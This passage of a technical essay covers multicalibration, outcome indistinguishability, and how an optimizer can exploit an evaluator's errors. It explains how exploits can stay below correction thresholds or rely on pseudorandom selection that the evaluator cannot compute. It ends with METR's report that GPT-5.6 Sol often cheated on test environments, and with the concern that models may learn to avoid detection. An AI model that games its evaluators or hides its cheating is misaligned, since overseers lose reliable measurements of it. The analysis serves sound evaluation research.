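In the example, the evaluator's squared distance from $p^*$ is 0.2. Lowering the scores of the 100 wrong short programs to 0 reduces the distance to 0.136. The scores of the other 400 short programs are now too low. Raising them to 1 reduces the distance to 0.12 and leaves the optimizer nothing to exploit among short programs. It could then turn to the 300 wrong long programs, which score 0.4, and two more corrections would reduce the distance to zero.

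This is an inference from the theorem about audit and update, which concerns an auditor who searches for failed tests rather than an optimizer that profits from them. It depends on four conditions:

- People observe the true outcomes of the cases that the optimizer submits.
- The reference distribution, over which the squared distance is an average, stays fixed.
- Each exploit has an advantage above $\varepsilon$ on that distribution.
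- The evaluator can compute the rule by which the optimizer selects its cases.

People can often observe outcomes that are easy to check, such as a program crashing. They may not be able to tell when a program contains a subtle security flaw, or when a bridge design will fail only after 30 years. An evaluator is most useful when outcomes are hard to observe like this. A stronger optimizer is more likely to produce errors that nobody notices, so its exploits go uncorrected even if they are large.

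The developer can partly control whether the reference distribution stays fixed, because an archive of past cases doesn't change. But a stronger optimizer may write programs unlike any in the archive. Correcting the scores of these programs doesn't change the squared distance on the archive, so the bound on the number of corrections doesn't limit how many new kinds of program the optimizer can invent. If the developer adds the new programs to the archive, the squared distance is averaged over a different distribution and may go up again.

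A fixed distribution isn't essential if the evaluator learns the outcome after every case. *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization* (2021) lets an adversary pick each case and its chance of a yes, and proves that a forecaster can still be multicalibrated over the whole record. With $g$ groups and $b$ ranges of predictions, after $T$ rounds the total error in any range within any group, divided by $T$, is on average at most about

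$$4\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2gb)}{T}}$$

For 1,000 groups and ten ranges, this is 0.126 after 10,000 rounds and 0.013 after a million. An average of 0.126 over 10,000 rounds would still let an optimizer submit nearly 1,600 worthless programs that each score 0.8. The list of groups must also include the optimizer's exploits from the start.

Better algorithms help less when an opponent chooses the cases than in ordinary use. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm whose error shrinks faster when the sequence of cases is easy. The $T^{2/3}$ lower bound for multicalibration and the $T^{0.543}$ lower bound for calibration alone apply only to the worst sequences. An optimizer that gains from the evaluator's errors has an incentive to look for those sequences.

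An optimizer can avoid correction by using exploits that fall below the size threshold. In the example, a developer who corrects only exploits with an advantage above 0.1 would never correct the 100 wrong programs. Lowering the threshold increases the number of exploits that may need correcting. If each one covers a millionth of all cases with an error of 0.8, the formula allows about 390,000 of them, and the optimizer benefits from each until someone notices it.

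The last condition is the hardest to meet against a stronger optimizer. To lower its predictions on $S$, the evaluator has to recognise the cases in $S$, and knowing which programs failed last week isn't enough to identify the ones that will fail next week. If a pseudorandom function determines which programs are wrong, and only the optimizer has the key, people could observe thousands of failures and still be unable to predict the next one efficiently. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator avoids this problem by running the prover's own program. A developer who can't run the optimizer has to learn its selection rule from examples, which is sometimes possible but can be as hard as breaking a cipher.

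### Shifts that the developer can list beforehand

An evaluator is more likely to stay reliable when cases change for reasons unrelated to its errors, such as when a hospital adopts a predictor that another hospital trained on younger patients. In 2022, Michael Kim and others introduced a property called universal adaptability for this situation. *Multi-CATE* (2024) describes it as having a small bias in the estimated average outcome after any of a broad class of unknown shifts in the distribution of cases.

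The usual method is propensity reweighting, which compares old cases with new ones, estimates how much more common each kind of case has become, and weights the old outcomes accordingly. It needs a sample of the new cases and must be repeated for every new population. According to *HappyMap* (2023), Kim and others showed that a predictor that is multicalibrated, or even just multiaccurate, with respect to a class of reweightings can do about as well as the best reweighting in that class without seeing any new cases.

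The reason is the bound $W\varepsilon$ from the start of this section. Suppose 90% of a company's submissions are long programs instead of 50%, so that $w$ is 1.8 for long programs and 0.2 for short ones. The evaluator that gives 0.4 to long programs and 0.8 to short ones predicts that 44% of the new submissions will be correct, which is the true rate. An evaluator that gives 0.6 to every program would still predict 60%.

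*Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) reports that in recent comparisons, multicalibrated predictors matched and often beat propensity reweighting, both overall and within subgroups. These results assume that the shift changes only the mix of cases, not the probability of a yes for any given case. The hospital example would violate this assumption if the second hospital gave better treatment that its records didn't show.

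An optimizer also shifts the mix of cases when it chooses which ones to submit. If it submits only the 100 wrong short programs, $w$ is 10 for those programs and 0 for all others. Universal adaptability covers this shift if the developer included that weighting in the class and made $\varepsilon$ small enough. A developer who listed shifts in age, region or program length would not have included it, and an optimizer can look for weightings missing from the list.

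### Predictions that change the outcomes

Sometimes a prediction affects the outcome instead of the mix of cases. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, give the example of American schools that use software to predict which students will fail to graduate. If a school helps a student because the software predicted failure, and the student then graduates, the prediction looks wrong even though it served the school's purpose.

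Kim and Perdomo let Nature's probability depend on the decision as well as the case, so $p^*(i, a)$ is the chance that case $i$ has a yes outcome after decision $a$. A predictor has to estimate this chance for every possible decision. They extend OI by comparing real and simulated outcomes under the decisions that various rules would make. These rules include the best one according to the predictor, so the tests cover the cases and decisions that someone who trusted the predictor would choose. Ordinary calibration on past data doesn't test these choices, which is why the refugee model could look accurate and still mislead.

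One of the paper's examples shows why fitting a standard model isn't enough. Suppose a school has two equally common types of student and offers two types of support. Matching the support to the student raises the chance of graduating to $1/2 + \beta$, and a mismatch lowers it to $1/2 - \beta$. If the school assigns support at random, neither student type nor support type by itself is correlated with graduation. A logistic regression that adds separate effects for student type and support type therefore predicts 1/2 for everyone. The test that follows the rule "match the support to the student" detects the error with an advantage of $\beta$.

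They prove that a predictor of moderate size can pass all these tests and serve many goals at once, including opposite ones such as raising and lowering the rate of yes outcomes. Its size grows as a polynomial in the size of the rules and losses and in the number of possible decisions, divided by $\varepsilon^2$, and doesn't depend on how complicated Nature is. The proof again uses audit and update. The predictor outputs the probabilities for all decisions together, which prevents copies of it from multiplying as they do for tests with oracle access.

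The result also covers shifts in the mix of cases, if the developer lists the shifts beforehand and none makes any case more than $W$ times as common. The predictor's size then grows by a factor of $W^2$, because keeping the error below $\varepsilon$ after a shift means keeping it below $\varepsilon/W$ before it.

But these shifts come from outside. Kim and Perdomo assume that decisions can't change which cases appear, and they say their model doesn't cover strategic classification, where people alter what they submit to get a better decision. An optimizer that writes programs to score well with an evaluator is doing the same thing. Kim and Perdomo's learning algorithm also needs data from a randomised trial. For an evaluator of bridge designs, that could mean building some designs at random, including ones that experts expect to collapse.

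### Whether exploits are inevitable

An optimizer that can always find a rare enough case might seem able to defeat any evaluator. Nayebi (2026) makes a similar claim in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calling reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure) "globally inevitable" when there are many possible situations and agents have limited resources.

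His model has $N$ agents, some human and some AI, who exchange messages about $M$ objectives. Each objective gives a value between 0 and 1 to each of $D$ possible states of the world. The agents may start with different beliefs about how likely each state is. They agree when, with high probability, their expected values for every objective are within $\varepsilon$ of each other.

Nayebi proves that in the worst case, $N$ agents with $M$ objectives must exchange at least on the order of $MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, however much computing power they have. Ignoring constants, ten agents with 1,000 objectives and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ would need roughly 660,000 bits, which is less than a typical photograph takes up. The requirement becomes prohibitive only with enormous numbers of objectives or agents, for example a separate objective for every state.

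The claim about reward hacking rests mainly on a different result, about agents with limited computing power. These agents can learn about an objective only by evaluating it on particular states, and about each other's beliefs only by drawing random states from them. Nayebi shows that two agents' beliefs can differ by as little as $\nu$ in a way that forces any protocol of a certain type, which builds a tree of random samples, to draw on the order of $1/\nu$ samples before the first message. He chooses beliefs with $\nu$ of about $e^{-D}$, so the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of states.

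Random draws seldom turn up a rare case, and until they do, nobody can know what score it should get. This basic point is sound, and the $\varepsilon/m$ bound reflects it too. But the exponential growth comes from the choice of beliefs. With 50 equally likely states, it takes about 50 draws to see a particular one, whereas a state of probability $e^{-50}$ takes about $5 \times 10^{21}$.

(For agents with unlimited computing power, he also proves a bound that grows only in proportion to $D$. It assumes that each bit of a message can change the agents' beliefs by at most a fixed factor, and that they first reach common beliefs by a particular method.)

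The proof also doesn't include an optimizer. It shows that agents who learn by sampling can miss a rare state, but reward hacking requires something that finds the state and gains from it. An optimizer that sampled states at random would need about as many draws as the agents would to find it. It can exploit the gap only if it has a better way to search, such as reading the evaluator's code or understanding what makes a program fail. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect unexamined cases in a large space, but whether an optimizer exploits them depends on its abilities.

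Nayebi recommends giving up on covering all states equally and concentrating on those where errors would do the most harm, for example by deliberately searching for them and setting a separate error limit for each group. In terms of the $\varepsilon/m$ bound, this means choosing a reference distribution in which dangerous cases are common. If the 100 wrong short programs made up half of the reference cases instead of a tenth, an evaluator with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the right test in its class could overestimate them by at most 0.2. But the developer would first have to find such programs, and a stronger optimizer may find kinds that the developer never thought to look for.

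## What has been measured on trained and deployed models

Experiments use much smaller classes of tests than the theorems allow, often a list of ten or twenty groups. These experiments can still show how much a predictor improves when developers correct it for the listed groups, and what happens to groups that aren't listed.

### Correcting for a short list of groups

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) examined how often ordinary training already produces a multicalibrated predictor. They used five tabular datasets (such as census records and mortgage applications), two image datasets and two text datasets. For each dataset, they listed 10 to 20 overlapping groups that a developer might want to protect, such as Black women, married people over 60, or online comments that mention Muslims.

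They compared three treatments of the same models. The first left the trained model unchanged. The second applied ordinary calibration, which adjusts the scores without using the groups. The third applied multicalibration, using either the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues or a later family of algorithms based on games. They measured the calibration error of the worst group, roughly the average gap between the predictions for that group and its actual rates of yes outcomes.

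On four of the five tabular datasets, neural networks gained little or nothing from multicalibration. In one of these, a survey of about 11,000 people's use of medical care, the worst group's error was 0.086 before any correction. The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues raised this error to 0.104 and lowered accuracy from 86.4% to 83.5%. The game-based algorithms lowered the original error to 0.076, a change smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Cruder models gained much more. For naive Bayes, which treats each attribute as independent evidence, the worst group's error fell from 0.287 to 0.104, but ordinary calibration reduced it to 0.122 without using a list of groups.

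Multicalibration also leaves less data for training. A neural network usually fits its training data so closely that an auditor can't find errors there to correct, so the developer has to hold some data back. On the mortgage data, where multicalibration did help neural networks, Hansen and colleagues got the best results for the worst group by holding back 40% of the training data, and the highest accuracy by holding back 10%. Choosing the 40% split lowered accuracy by about 2%.

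The results were better for images and text, where there was more data. Multicalibration reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments. In one experiment on medical images, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02 with almost no loss of accuracy. In another on product reviews, the error fell from 0.094 to 0.047, while accuracy fell from 86.7% to 84.8%. For a language model that detects toxic comments, multicalibration reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.043, but ordinary calibration reduced it more, to 0.032.

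Hansen and colleagues tried many settings for each algorithm and reported the best, so a developer who tries only a few may do worse. They repeated the tabular experiments with a second list of groups and reached similar conclusions, but they measured errors only on groups they had listed. They note that one can nearly always find a group on which an imperfect predictor fails, for example by collecting the cases it gets wrong.

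### Groups that nobody listed

According to *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026), existing multicalibration algorithms are awkward to use partly because they round predictions to a fixed set of values at every step. Users must also list the groups, and *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that many engineers at Meta struggled to decide which ones to include.

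MCGrad needs only a list of attributes, such as age and country. It trains small decision trees, with at most five leaves each, to correct the current predictions. The trees can use both the attributes and the predictions themselves, so a leaf might contain adults in one country with a prediction below 0.3. In effect, MCGrad searches through sample-access tests. A correction can give the same prediction to cases that previously had different ones, which can create new errors. MCGrad therefore repeats the process until the error on separate validation data stops falling.

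Tax and colleagues tried it on 11 public datasets with between 11,000 and 3.2 million cases, starting each time from a simple logistic regression. For each group, they found the range of predictions with the largest total error and divided that error by the typical size of chance errors. The highest result over all groups was the predictor's score. They calculated it once for a short list of fewer than 15 groups and once for a large collection of groups that a program generated by combining attributes. The table shows the average reduction in the score:

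| Method | Short list | Generated groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 54% | 56.1% |
| Tree-based method given the short list | 51% | 11.9% |
| Algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, given the short list | 36% | 1.4% |
| Ordinary calibration (isotonic regression) | 16% | 9.6% |

The two methods that relied on the short list did much better on it than on the generated groups, as expected from the definition of multicalibration. MCGrad did about equally well on both. The methods differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a larger class. The generated groups are also limited to combinations of recorded attributes.

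MCGrad reduced the score by 93% on one of the two largest datasets, but by only 4% on one with 30,000 cases and 2.8% on the smallest, which had little detectable error to begin with. Stopping after one round more than doubled the final score on six of the datasets. The wider search didn't reduce overall accuracy on the public datasets. Log loss, a measure of error that penalises confident mistakes heavily, fell by 10.4% on average and never rose.

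MCGrad took about 20 microseconds per prediction whether it checked 10 groups or 1,000, while the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues took about 5,000 microseconds with 1,000 groups.

Tax and colleagues say their results contradict the finding that ordinary calibration is often good enough. Part of the disagreement may be about measurement. Their score divides each error by the size of error expected from chance, which shrinks as a group grows. The uncorrected predictors scored 29 on average. In a group of a million cases, 40% of which have a positive outcome, a score of 29 corresponds to an error of only about 0.014. Hansen and colleagues called improvements of up to 0.01 marginal. So a correction can remove an error that is real but too small to matter for many decisions.

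Meta has also used MCGrad on live products. Tax and colleagues report results for 147 models:

- On one platform, they ran live trials of 27 models that already used a form of ordinary calibration. MCGrad did significantly better on 24 of them, and those versions replaced the existing ones.
- On another platform, they compared 120 models with and without MCGrad. Log loss improved for 88.7% of them and overall calibration error for 86%. The median change in calibration error was a fall of 54%.

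Calibration error rose by at least 7.6% for a tenth of the 120 models, and by at least 26% for a tenth of the 65 models in a second round. Tax and colleagues examined some of the models that got worse and blamed most of the failures on engineers' mistakes, such as using training and test data from different populations. The theorems assume a fixed distribution, so they don't cover such mismatches.

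These production figures come from the company that built the method. They also describe whole populations of cases, so they don't show whether the worst group improved.

### Confidence in a language model's answers

Evaluators can study language models as well as use them in place of human experts. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) built predictors of whether Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, answers a question correctly. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU and MMLU-Pro and short-answer questions from TriviaQA and PopQA.

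Earlier work had multicalibrated such predictors on topics like medicine and law. Fedorova and colleagues added groups based on the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Each group corresponded to a question about this reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or considered several plausible answers, and a second language model answered the questions.

They give an example of an error that the topics alone concealed. Among answers about computer security that the topic-based predictor rated 70–80% likely to be correct, the average prediction was 76.1% and the actual rate was 74.7%. But when the written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, only 50% were correct. The rate for the others was 90.6%. The percentages imply 34 answers in the first set and 53 in the second, so these rates are imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 40 percentage points.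 (Fedorova and colleagues did pick this topic as an illustration.)

They corrected the predictor with a form of audit and update that always makes the most valuable correction available. The table shows its mean squared error on new questions:

| Questions | Uncorrected | Topics only | Reasoning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.233 | 0.127 | 0.113 | 0.112 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.163 | 0.141 | 0.139 |
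| TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.163 |
| PopQA | 0.382 | 0.114 | 0.125 | 0.109 |

Adding the reasoning groups to the topics reduced the error by between 4.5% and 15%. This is direct evidence that a larger class of tests can help, because the starting predictor and the algorithm were the same. But most of the total improvement didn't require any groups. On MMLU, ordinary calibration alone reduced the error from 0.233 to 0.137.

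On the worst topic, calibration error was about the same with the larger class as with topics alone, and neither class did better on all four sets of questions. The extra tests mainly helped the predictor separate right answers from wrong ones within a topic. To use them, a developer needs answers already marked right or wrong and a second model to label the reasoning behind every answer.

A longer list can make the final predictor worse. In an example from Fedorova and colleagues, three equally common kinds of case have true probabilities of 1, 0 and 0.6, and the predictor initially gives them 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. If the only group on the list contains the first two kinds, the algorithm corrects both, and the predictions become 1, 0 and 0.2.

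If the list also includes the group of all cases, the most valuable correction is to raise both predictions of 0.2 to 0.8, the average for those two kinds. All three kinds then have the same prediction, and no group on the list can separate the first kind from the second again. With the tolerance used in the example, the algorithm stops there. The mean squared distance to $p^*$ is 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the shorter list. Each update still reduces this distance, as the theorem requires, but a different order of updates can leave the final predictions much farther from $p^*$.

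Predictors fitted to one set of questions did best on that set, but those that used the reasoning groups transferred fairly well to the other sets. Fedorova and colleagues did not use the predictor's scores to train Qwen3-8B, so the experiment can't show whether the reasoning groups would stay informative if a model were trained to write reasoning that scores highly.

### Learning a distinguisher from data

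A developer can also train a program to look for faults without naming any groups. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* does this in four steps:

1. For each held-out case, draw a simulated outcome from the classifier's probabilities.
2. Use part of the held-out data to train a distinguisher that gives higher scores to simulated outcomes than to real ones.
3. On the rest, calculate how often a simulated outcome scores higher than a real one. If the distinguisher has learned nothing, this happens about half the time.
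4. Subtract one half, and allow for chance, to get a lower bound on how far the classifier is from Nature. (The bound holds with 95% confidence.)

To avoid wasting data, the method repeats this five times, so that every case is used for both training and measurement.

Yuchen Chen and Jing Lei trained three classifiers on 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and tested them on 60,000. Two of the classifiers, a random forest and XGBoost, were right about 95% of the time, but the lower bound was 0.12 for the random forest and 0.014 for XGBoost. On images of clothing, the random forest had an accuracy of 86% and a lower bound of 0.070, while XGBoost had an accuracy of 87% and a lower bound of 0.021.

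The best possible distinguisher has an advantage of at least twice the bound, so some test can tell the random forest's simulated digits from real labels with an advantage of at least 0.24. For XGBoost, this lower bound is about 0.03. The random forest is as good as XGBoost at naming the digit, but its probabilities describe how often each label occurs much less accurately.

The low bounds for XGBoost may be partly due to the search, because the distinguisher was also an XGBoost program and may have missed some of the same patterns as the classifier. In a separate simulation, only five of 200 attributes affected the outcome. A distinguisher designed to look for a few important attributes detected the classifier's errors more reliably than two general-purpose ones given the same 1,000 cases.

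### A test-taker that strains the evaluator

None of these experiments lets an optimizer choose cases to exploit the predictor's errors, so none tests whether the theorems' guarantees hold against a stronger optimizer. Guan and Hou did train two sides against each other in their debate experiment, but the prover barely improved.

A measurement from June 2026 gives some idea of how a capable model can affect an evaluator, although this evaluator has no outcome indistinguishability or multicalibration guarantee. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimates it from a collection of software tasks.

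GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate depends heavily on how one scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
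| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest and far beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR instead used other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of the best existing models.

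This is a single case, not a controlled experiment. METR didn't vary the strength of the model or the number of checks, and it believes the wording of the instructions can also affect how often models cheat. So the result can't show how much a larger class of tests would have helped. It does show that an evaluator's errors on the particular submissions a model produces can dominate the final measurement.

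METR could treat the cheating separately only because it had detected it. Likewise, a developer can turn an exploit into a new test only after detecting it. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved fairly openly, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR says it could become more concerned if future models appeared to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.
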